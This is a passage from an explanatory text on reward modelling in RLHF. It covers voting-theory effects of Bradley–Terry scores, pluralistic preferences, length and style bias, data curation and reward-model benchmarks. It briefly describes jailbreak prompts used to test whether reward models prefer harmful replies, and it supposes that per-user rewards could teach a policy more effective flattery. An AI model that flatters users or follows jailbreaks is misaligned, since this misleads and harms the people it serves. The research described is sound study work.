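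The scale of the scores also matters because of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The formula Raheja and Pochhi give for the best policy under this penalty multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the output's score, and β is now the strength of the penalty. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. More consistent raters lead to larger gaps between scores, so a reward model trained on their comparisons would move the policy further from its starting point unless the developer also raised the penalty.

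## What the score means when raters want different things

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each output has one true value and that raters disagree because they perceive it imperfectly. But raters may see the outputs clearly and still disagree because they want different things. Training still produces one score per output, so in effect it combines the conflicting preferences by a voting rule.

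### How fitting a score counts votes

Suppose 55% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A is most raters' first choice and beats each rival by 55 to 45. But if the developer collects the same number of comparisons for every pair, the fitted score puts B first:

| Output | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total | Fitted score (A set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
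| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

Averaged over many raters, each pair pushes an output's score by the output's actual win rate minus the win rate the model predicts. The scores stop moving when these pushes cancel, which happens when each output's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual win rates. Here the model ends up predicting that B beats A 63% of the time and C 82% of the time, which matches B's actual total of 1.45. An output with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, and therefore a higher total, so the scores must rank the outputs by total wins.

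Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. In an election with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. A hundred of these raters would give A 110 points, B 145 and C 45.

B scores higher than A only because C is included, even though almost nobody would choose C. Every rater prefers B to C, so B gets a full win from that pair, while A gets only 0.55 of a win from its pair with C. B's higher score is defensible, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 45% of raters. A developer who has to give everyone the same output might want that compromise. But the model also predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

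The choice of pairs affects these scores too, and here it can change the winner:

| Comparisons collected | A's lead over B | B's lead over C |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | −0.53 | 1.52 |
| A–B pairs ten times as often as the others | 0.11 | 1.19 |
| No B–C pairs | 0.20 | 0 |

If the data contain no B–C pairs, B and C get the same score, even though every rater prefers B to C. A gets the highest score once A–B pairs are more than 4.5 times as common as each of the other two kinds of pair.

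Near-copies have a similar effect. If the language model writes nine versions of A that raters can't tell apart, and the developer pairs all the outputs equally often, each version of A gets more total wins than B (5.10 against 5.05). How often the model writes similar outputs can therefore change which output wins, even if no rater changes their mind. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes work from 2025 that makes the fit robust to such copies by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss.

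### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, including who the rater is, which instructions they had, and random lapses of judgement. It proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry score to such data orders the outputs by their Borda count, whatever the hidden context is. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value for each output. Real reward models don't meet these conditions, so the theorem is only a rough guide to what they learn.

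Their main example is a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while each of the other 20% gains 20 units. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but users prefer the response without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

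Comparisons don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, for this reason, no method can always rank outputs by average benefit from comparisons alone. The fitted scores do give that ranking when the disagreement is only noise, meaning that hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output, independently.

They also simulated outputs numbered from 0 to 1. All raters valued an output at its number if that number was 0.8 or less. Above 0.8, half the raters valued an output at twice its number and the rest valued it at zero, so its average value was still its number. The Borda count ranks an output worth 0.9 on average level with one worth 0.4, and the fitted scores closely followed the Borda count.

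The Borda count gives little weight to extreme preferences. This hurts the low-income students but could be useful elsewhere because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

It can also reward dishonesty. If the 55% who prefer A claimed to like C better than B, B's total would fall from 1.45 to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, so A would win with 1.10. A hired rater who judges unrelated pairs has little reason to do this and little chance of succeeding, but an organised group of users rating a chatbot's replies might have a reason to try and a real chance of success.

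#### Raters with different instructions

To study hidden context in real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. When a reward model is trained on both kinds, its input doesn't show which of the two a rater was judging. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. One is a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one.

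The ordinary model trained on helpfulness alone preferred the harmful reply 52.4% of the time, which makes sense because a refusal isn't helpful. The model trained on harmlessness alone preferred the harmful reply only 3.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time.

Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each output. In one version, the network outputs an average μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a rater prefers s1 to s2 is

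Φ((μ1 − μ2) ÷ √(σ1² + σ2²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread pulls the prediction towards 50% even when the averages are far apart, so the network can learn a large spread for outputs that win and lose unpredictably. Another version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, much like the grades from 1 to 9 described earlier.

The spread can show that something is missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that, with the average-and-spread version, the text itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

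A developer can also use the distribution cautiously, by ranking outputs on a score near the bottom of their range (the 1st percentile) instead of on the average:

| Reward model trained on both kinds of data | Harmful reply preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, ranked cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
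| Separate probabilities, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Separate probabilities, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself, since both versions did worse than the ordinary score when replies were ranked by average. The improvement came from ranking replies cautiously. The researchers compared existing replies and didn't train a chatbot on these scores, so the effect on a finished model is unknown. A developer who knows which instructions each rater followed could also train two reward models and choose how to combine them. The distribution is more useful when nobody recorded the difference, for example when raters read the same instructions in different ways.

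Ranking answers cautiously is also a value judgement. It suits cases where one group's objection should count as a veto, as with harmful instructions. But the Pell Grant answer divides raters too, and a cautious ranking could push it even further down.

### Which voting standards the score fails

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, judges voting rules by the conditions, or axioms, that they satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward learning against two of them:

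- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one output to another, the score must too.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores must produce that ranking.

The 55/45 example violates majority consistency. A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, yet the fitted order is B, A, C. The example doesn't violate Pareto optimality, and no Borda count can. If everyone prefers one output to another, the preferred output does at least as well as the other against every other output and wins their direct comparison, so it has more total wins.

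Ge and colleagues showed that this guarantee disappears when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. Their proof uses a small set of outputs, which we can illustrate by calling the two features length and warmth:

| Reply | Length | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 |
| G | Slightly less than F | Slightly more than F |

Suppose 60% of raters rank the first three replies D, E, F, and 40% rank them F, E, D. Each step down the majority's ranking is one unit of length, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts all its weight on length and none on warmth. Now suppose that everyone prefers G to F, the majority because they care a lot about warmth and the minority because they like short replies. The fitted score still ranks F above G, because F is longer. G differs so little from F that getting this pair wrong adds almost nothing to the loss, while changing the weights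 would make the fit worse on the larger differences. (The full proof also adds near-copies of D and E.)

The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses. It holds even when raters supply complete rankings, all pairs count equally, and each rater's own ranking could come from a weighted sum of the same features. Fitting the reward function to the majority's choice on each pair, instead of to individual choices, restores majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues proved that any rule that uses only the majority choices sometimes violates Pareto optimality in this setting.

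It is less clear whether this matters for large reward models. The last layer of such a network usually computes a weighted sum of features, but training also changes those features, and the theorem applies directly only if they are frozen. The theorem also shows only that violations are possible, without establishing how common they are.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It counts how many rivals each output beats by a majority, then puts the output with the most wins first, if a weighted sum of the features allows this. It fills each later place in the same way, and never ranks an output below one that everyone likes less. The rule requires the majority preference for each pair, but most pairs of texts have only one label, so a developer would have to estimate the majorities, for instance by fitting a separate model to each rater. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear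 Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm for weighted sums, which violated the two axioms less often than the Bradley–Terry fit on both artificial and real preference data.

### When majorities go in circles

Sometimes no ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. Suppose a third of raters rank the outputs A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every rater is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. Each output's win rates against the other two add up to 1, so all three get the same score, and the reward model predicts a 50/50 split on every pair even though raters split 67 to 33.

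This is Condorcet's voting paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proved that scores can match the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The 55/45 example has no cycle, so such scores exist, but fitting doesn't find them.

Liu, Long and colleagues also proved that with at least three raters whose rankings vary randomly, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of outputs grows. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. Three raters can then rank three outputs in 216 ways, and 12 of these (about 6%) form a cycle. With hundreds of outputs there are millions of possible trios, so at least one is very likely to be cyclic. Most trios would still not be cyclic, and real raters agree far more than random rankings would.

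#### Evidence from judgements of text

Most measurements of cycles in judgements of text use language models as judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports inconsistent trios in 2% of cases when GPT-4o supplies the labels.

Cycles like these aren't strong evidence against a single score, because noise can produce them too. If each comparison were decided by a coin flip, a cycle would appear 25% of the time. The earlier example with gaps of 0.99 and 0.41 would produce one 17% of the time, even though the Bradley–Terry model fits it perfectly. The test has to distinguish cycles caused by noise from cycles that no single ordering could produce.

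Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did this by asking seven language models to compare the same pairs repeatedly. They used a condition that holds for any single ordering with the same kind of independent noise on every item. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The earlier example of rates that no scores fit (73%, 60% and 65%) breaks this condition without forming a cycle.

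In nearly every case, the violations were larger than random noise around a single ranking would produce, even after the researchers controlled for wording and the order of the options. When one model had to choose which person a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted the choices better than a single ordering. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to people's answers to the same kind of dilemma, and needed the equivalent of about 2.6 orderings. This suggests that human moral choices come from several orderings, though it doesn't show how often people's judgements of text form cycles. The models also broke the condition on factual questions, such as which of two cities is larger, so a violation doesn't necessarily indicate conflicting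 values.

A single rater could also produce a cycle by judging different pairs on different criteria. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested a model on cycles built this way, using honesty to decide one pair, helpfulness another, and so on. These cycles were constructed deliberately, so they can't show how often raters switch criteria.

#### Learning preferences without a score

A network can read two outputs together and predict the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other, instead of giving each output a single score. It can then represent a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because its prediction for one pair doesn't have to follow from its predictions for the others. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its predictions also don't depend on which pairs the developer collected most often.

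When preferences form a cycle, there is no best output to train towards. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cycle of equal thirds, this policy produces each output a third of the time, which is also the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors.

The difference from ordinary training is clearest when the groups are slightly unequal. Suppose the three groups make up 36%, 32% and 32% of raters. A now has the highest total, 1.04, so a policy that only maximises the score always writes A. The equilibrium policy writes A 36% of the time, B 28% and C 36%. If the second group became the largest, the score-maximising policy would switch entirely to B, but the equilibrium policy would change only slightly.

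Removing the score doesn't necessarily protect a minority of raters. Liu, Long and colleagues proved that the equilibrium policy mixes outputs only when no single output beats all the others. Munos and colleagues suggest that such a mixture fits diverse preferences better, but in the 55/45 example A beats the others, so the equilibrium policy always writes A, which 45% of raters like least. The Borda count would have selected B, their first choice.

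In training, the policy writes one output, an opponent writes another, and the reward is the predicted probability that people prefer the policy's output. Munos and colleagues got their best results when the opponent was a blend of the current policy and the starting model. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 language model as the judge. The best version beat a conventionally trained model about 60% of the time. A version trained only against the starting model beat that model 94% of the time, but won only 15% of its comparisons with the conventionally trained model. The researchers say the experiment doesn't show which approach is better, since they tuned neither carefully and the two relied on different learned models.

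The method needs a second output and an opponent at every training step. It also doesn't score single outputs, so other tasks take more computation. Scoring 500 answers takes 500 runs of an ordinary reward model, but comparing every pair takes 124,750 runs of the preference model. A policy that mixes its outputs may also give two people different answers to the same question for no reason either could see. The preference model still predicts the choice of an average person, so it can learn that 45% of people prefer B but not which people do.

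### Whose preferences, or whose standards

When raters want different things, the simplest response is to keep one shared score and say whose judgements it represents, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. Others can then see whom the developer consulted and object to the choice. The Borda count is also a reasonable way to compromise when the pairs are well balanced.

But naming the raters doesn't help those who are outvoted. The Pell Grant chatbot could describe its users accurately and still fail the poorer ones. Optimisation makes this worse because, as Raheja and Pochhi explain, a policy that maximises a score without any penalty for drifting from its starting model will write only the top-scoring output, even if it leads by very little. A developer can recruit more people from a minority or give their comparisons more weight, but the comparisons can't show how much weight is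 fair, so the developer has to decide.

Another option is to learn separate rewards for different groups or individuals. This would let the chatbot mention the grant only to students who might need it. But the usual pairwise comparisons may not reveal the groups. If half of raters rank three outputs A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the different types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three outputs. A developer who can't find the groups in existing data would have to collect such rankings or ask people about themselves.

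Personal rewards also need reliable data from each person, and in the memory study described earlier, users changed about a third of their answers within three days. More seriously, a personal reward can reflect a person's weaknesses as well as their values. People tend to give higher ratings to replies that take their side, so a reward fitted to one user could produce more effective flattery than a shared one. It would also leave out the preferences of everyone else the answer affects. Developers could limit personalisation to things like tone and level of detail and keep shared rules for accuracy and harm, but they would still have to choose those rules.

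In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. A preference doesn't include the reasons behind it, and some values may not be comparable on a single scale. A developer who maximises people's preferences also still has to decide which preferences are acceptable. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. A good admissions adviser, for instance, tells students about financial aid even if most of them would rather skip the subject. They also propose that the people an AI system affects should negotiate its standards.

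The main objection is that people also disagree about standards. They would have to negotiate what an assistant owes its users, and if they couldn't agree, they would need a way to combine their views, which brings back the problem of voting. Somebody must also apply the standards to each case, and written criteria don't always settle it, as with the flea-control summaries.

A defender of role-based standards can reply that people may agree more about what a job requires than about which outputs they would personally like. A wealthy student could find the Pell Grant paragraph useless and still think an adviser should include it. OpenAI drew on this idea when it asked InstructGPT's raters to think of a customer assistant. Researchers could test this claim by asking the same people which of two answers they would prefer to receive and which a good adviser should give, then checking whether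 they agree more on the second question.

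## Training a reward model and testing it against human raters

The reward model that learns from raters' comparisons is a language model with a small change at its output. Most of its ability to judge text comes from its earlier training on ordinary text.

### From language model to reward model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates layer by layer using the tokens that came before. A final layer then turns the hidden state into one number for each possible next token. Stiennon and colleagues took a model that they had already fine-tuned to write summaries and gave it a new final layer with a single output:

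r_θ(s; p) = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

Here h is the hidden state at the end of the text, a vector with 4,096 entries in their 6.7-billion-parameter model. The weights w start at random values, and training on comparisons adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

The network processes the prompt and the output as one continuous text. According to Lambert, the usual design takes the score from the last token's hidden state. The network works from left to right, so only the last hidden state can reflect the whole text. The hidden state after "Ann left", for example, can't reflect whether the summary goes on to name the right man.

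The reward model gives one score for the whole output because raters judged whole outputs. Many faults also can't be traced to a particular token, such as a summary's omission of the poster's question. But a single score doesn't indicate which of the policy's 40 words earned the reward. Lambert contrasts this design with two others, used mostly for reasoning problems. An outcome reward model predicts after every token how likely the solution is to reach the right answer, which requires data on whether the final answer was right. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning and requires a label for every step.

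Pretraining matters because comparisons contain so little information. A choice between two outputs provides at most one bit, so the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected contain at most about 8 kilobytes, far too little to teach a network English, let alone what counts as a faithful summary. But their models had already learned to detect differences between texts by training on 200 to 300 billion tokens, so the comparisons mainly had to teach them which differences mattered to raters.

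More recent experiments support this. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models from different language models and sets of comparisons. For some skills, the choice of language model mattered far more than the choice of comparisons. In mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is strong at the subject, outperformed reward models ten times larger built on other language models.

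Training on the comparisons is short. Stiennon and colleagues went through the data once, 64 comparisons at a time, for about 1,000 updates. The results depended on the order of the data and on the random starting weights, so they trained between three and ten versions and kept the most accurate. Lambert describes a single pass as the most common practice, because further passes can lead to overfitting. But Malik and colleagues trained eight of their 18 best reward models with two passes through the data.

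### More comparisons or a larger network

Stiennon and colleagues studied what limits accuracy by training reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, which is three doublings, added about 3 points. Going from the smallest network to the largest, a little more than six doublings, added about 11. If the trends continued, another 5 points would take about 1.5 million comparisons or a network about seven times larger. Collecting that many comparisons would take 23 times as many hours of raters' time, which helps explain why developers preferred larger networks.

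The trends can't continue indefinitely, since even a model that always predicted the majority choice would disagree with many individual raters' labels. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their 6.7-billion-parameter model was beginning to approach the accuracy of a single human.

### Matching raters on news articles

The researchers then tested the reward models on summaries of news articles. This was a large change of subject, since about two thirds of the Reddit posts in their dataset were about relationships. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with raters' choices 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 66.5%. Raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

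The larger model therefore did about as well as one more rater would have. If all pairs are equally hard and judges err independently, as assumed earlier, 66.9% agreement means that a rater picks the majority choice about 79% of the time, and 66.5% means that the reward model picks it about 78% of the time. But a model that always picked the majority choice would match single labels 79% of the time, so the reward model's agreement could still rise by 12 points. The possible gain is smaller if the pairs vary in difficulty.

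Even when a reward model is as accurate as a rater, its errors are harder to correct. Raters often make different mistakes, so a vote among three of them would pick the majority choice about 89% of the time in this example. Three copies of the reward model would all give the same answer, so their vote would stay at 78%. A developer who is unsure about a rater's label can ask another rater, but a reward model repeats its errors on similar texts.

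The test pairs also differ from the text that the reward model will score when it is used to train a policy. On pairs of summaries from policies trained on human feedback, the reward models agreed with raters 62% of the time. Agreement is lower on these pairs partly because the two summaries are more alike, which makes them harder for people to compare too. But these outputs matter most, because the policy learns from their scores.

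### Testing with edited summaries

An agreement rate also doesn't show which errors a judge makes. Stiennon and colleagues' role-swapping and shortening tests, described earlier, look for particular errors. The full results cover two sizes of reward model and all the small edits that raters made to improve summaries, which a separate group of people also judged:

| Test | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | People |
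|---|---|---|---|
| Original preferred to a version with the people's roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% | – |
| Improved version preferred to the original | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Improved version preferred when the edit shortened the summary | – | 62.6% | 76.4% |

The larger model was 1.3 points behind people on improvements overall but almost 14 points behind on improvements that shortened the text. It must therefore have done better on the other edits, and if more than about a tenth of the edits shortened the summary, it must have favoured the others more often than people did. A preference for length would produce both results, because it would lower the scores of edits that cut words and raise the scores of edits that added them.

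Role-swapping is a comparatively easy test because the swapped summary directly contradicts the post. In the shortening test, the better summary is the shorter one, so it better shows whether the model relies on length. A reward model can pass the role-swapping test almost every time and still fail the shortening test often enough to make a policy trained with it long-winded.

### Length and formatting

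Later reward models have had the same problem with style more generally. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether they detect subtle changes in content and whether style biases their scores. It pairs a correct response with one that contains an error, and varies the length and amount of formatting of each. In the easy condition the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the hard condition the incorrect one does.

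Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, tested many reward models this way. The figures show how often each model scored the correct response higher:

| Reward model | Correct response more elaborate | Same style | Wrong response more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
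| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The first two models picked the correct response less than half the time when the wrong one looked better, so style outweighed correctness in their scores. A developer who tested them only on pairs where the better answer was also more elaborate would have concluded that they were about 90% accurate.

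The simplest way to correct a reward model's bias toward long responses is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each word. If ten extra words raise the score by 0.5 regardless of content, a penalty of 0.05 per word cancels the effect. But the right length depends on the request. A question about tax law may need 300 words and a request for a slogan only five, so one penalty will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. Raters may also prefer a longer summary because it covers more of the post, and their choices don't show how much of that preference is for coverage rather than length.

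Another approach is to give the reward model the response's length explicitly. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) tested ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Given only the text, all ten scored below 0.74 on a measure of accuracy where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best score rose to 0.84 when the researchers added four measurements of each response: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely its meaning matched the prompt.

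This makes the reward model better at predicting choices, but it doesn't remove bias. If raters favour long responses, a model given the length can reproduce that preference more exactly. However, a developer can see the weight on length and decide whether to keep it. That is only partly possible here, because each measurement had little effect alone and influenced the score mainly in combination with the others.

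Removing a bias that raters share should make the reward model agree with them less often, so developers need a test that doesn't depend on raters' preferences, such as a pair in which one response contains a known error. Better training data can also help. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 lost 8.5 points when the wrong response had the better style, while the older Skywork model at the top of the table lost almost 30.

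### Cleaning 40 million comparisons

Liu and colleagues assumed that poor data was holding reward models back. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million after checking them in two stages. The first stage covered about one million pairs and went through eight rounds:

1. People checked a set of pairs closely, and the researchers trained a reward model on a larger set that language models had labelled.
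2. The researchers tested the reward model on the human-checked pairs and noted where it was wrong or unsure.
3. For each of these pairs, they retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked data.
4. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples, and the researchers combined their answers.

The number of pairs retrieved in step 3 depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human-checked choice. It is 8 if p is 0.5 or lower, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A pair that the model gets wrong brings in eight similar ones, a pair with p = 0.6 brings in four, and a pair with p = 0.95 brings in one. This concentrates the new labels on the kinds of pairs the model judges least accurately.

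The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the researchers didn't relabel the pair. If it disagreed, language models relabelled the pair. The researchers also trained another reward model only on human-checked pairs, and used its agreement with the labels as a further filter.

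A filter like this can preserve the first reward model's mistakes. If that model favours long answers, its scores will match labels that do the same, and those labels will pass without further review. The human-checked pairs limit this risk, and the RM-Bench results suggest that the filter did not preserve at least one bias, a preference for elaborate style, on a large scale. A bias that the checkers shared would be harder to find.

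The finished 8-billion-parameter model, built on Llama 3.1, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. An earlier version had beaten that larger model after training on only 290,000 of the curated pairs. On PPE Preference, the benchmark that uses real human preferences, the finished model scored 77.3, while the earlier open models scored between 59 and 64.

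All the new models used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Liu and colleagues also compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model, and the versions with modified losses did worse on average than the original. They caution that they tested only one family of models, but the results suggest that developers can gain more by checking their preference data than by changing the loss.

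The choice of base model still affected the score. With the same training data, the 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3, six and a half points lower than the one built on Llama 3.1.

### Benchmarks with right answers

A benchmark lets developers compare reward models on the same labelled responses. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used one. Each item has a chat, reasoning or safety prompt, a better response and a worse one. Top scores soon passed 90%, but Liu and colleagues found that reward models that rose from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently improve on newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models, 16 had the same base model or very similar training data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with those models.

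Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder and more useful. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users, which makes it less likely that a reward model has already trained on them. Outside the Ties category, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The table includes scores from mid-2025 for the best reward model and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that the researchers asked to judge the responses:

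| Category | Prompts | What the right response does | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | 96.7 | 88.1 |
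| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 1,865 | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The format could explain much of this drop, because a model must score the right response above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that scores the right response above any one wrong response 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent. The format's effect is probably smaller than this, because a model that underrates the right response will tend to score it below several wrong ones at once.

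The Ties category tests the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. When the prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. If it gives red a score of 5, green 2 and brown 1, the order is correct, but the gap between red and green is three times the gap between green and brown. A policy trained on these scores would learn to say "red" every time, with much less pressure to avoid brown.

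Most of the labels in RewardBench 2 don't come from human preferences. Two language models had to agree on which responses were factually accurate, programs checked whether responses followed precise instructions, and people verified the mathematics. The benchmark therefore tests whether a reward model scores correct responses higher, and correctness is closer to intended quality than a rater's choice. A reward model that perfectly predicted raters who like confident errors would do badly on it. But poems and advice can't be checked this way, and the Focus category tests only whether an answer is on topic.

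A year later, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested judges on five of the benchmark's categories but dropped Ties, because a judge that has to choose one best response can't be scored on a question with several best responses.

#### Predicting usefulness

Malik and colleagues checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is for best-of-N sampling. They had a language model write 16 answers to each question in several standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87. This is strong evidence for using the benchmark to choose a reward model for best-of-N, though most of the tests had checkable answers in mathematics, code or general knowledge.

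Benchmark scores were much less predictive of results in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained policies with 17 of the reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies that averaged around 60 on those tests, while the weakest reward models produced worse policies.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models often didn't improve the policy on these tests, mainly because of lineage. Results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different line of language models than the policy, and also when the two were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a good one, rather than download the top-ranked model.

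### Responses that people like equally

Benchmarks whose questions have one right answer can't show how reward models handle requests with many good answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings, from 1 to 5, for each of 15 responses to 50 open-ended prompts, a total of 18,750 ratings. They also had 25 people choose between the responses in each of 10 pairs per prompt. Most preference datasets have far fewer labels per item, so they can't distinguish a response that everyone finds average from one that some people love and others hate.

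The researchers compared the average human ratings with the scores of six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. The scores correlated less with the ratings among responses that people rated about equally and among responses that people disagreed about. The same was true of scores from language models used as judges.

But a drop in correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the reward models make larger errors on these responses. Suppose that human ratings and a reward model's errors are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between ratings and scores is then 0.71. If we keep only responses with similar ratings, so that the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45 even though the errors are as large as before. Disagreement among raters can also lower the correlation, because it makes their average rating less certain.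 If about half of 25 raters give a 5 and the rest give a 1, the average has a standard error of about 0.4.

The practical problem remains even if the errors are no larger. Jiang and colleagues point out that reward models give different scores to responses that people like equally, so training pushes the policy towards one of them for no good reason. Over many prompts, this could make the policy's writing more uniform than its users want.

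Language models already give very similar answers. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers compared time to a river and most of the rest to a weaver. The researchers don't claim that reward models caused this. Pretraining data or training on other models' outputs could also have caused it. To test whether reward models contributed, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training on a reward.

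### Accurate scores that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why a reward model's accuracy on pairs can fail to predict its usefulness in training. Accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between scores, which matter in reinforcement learning. Training makes an output more likely according to how much its score exceeds the average, so if all the outputs the policy usually writes have nearly the same score, the policy learns almost nothing.

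They measure this separation by the variance of the scores across the policy's own outputs for a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn at random:

variance = ½ × average of (r(s1; p) − r(s2; p))²

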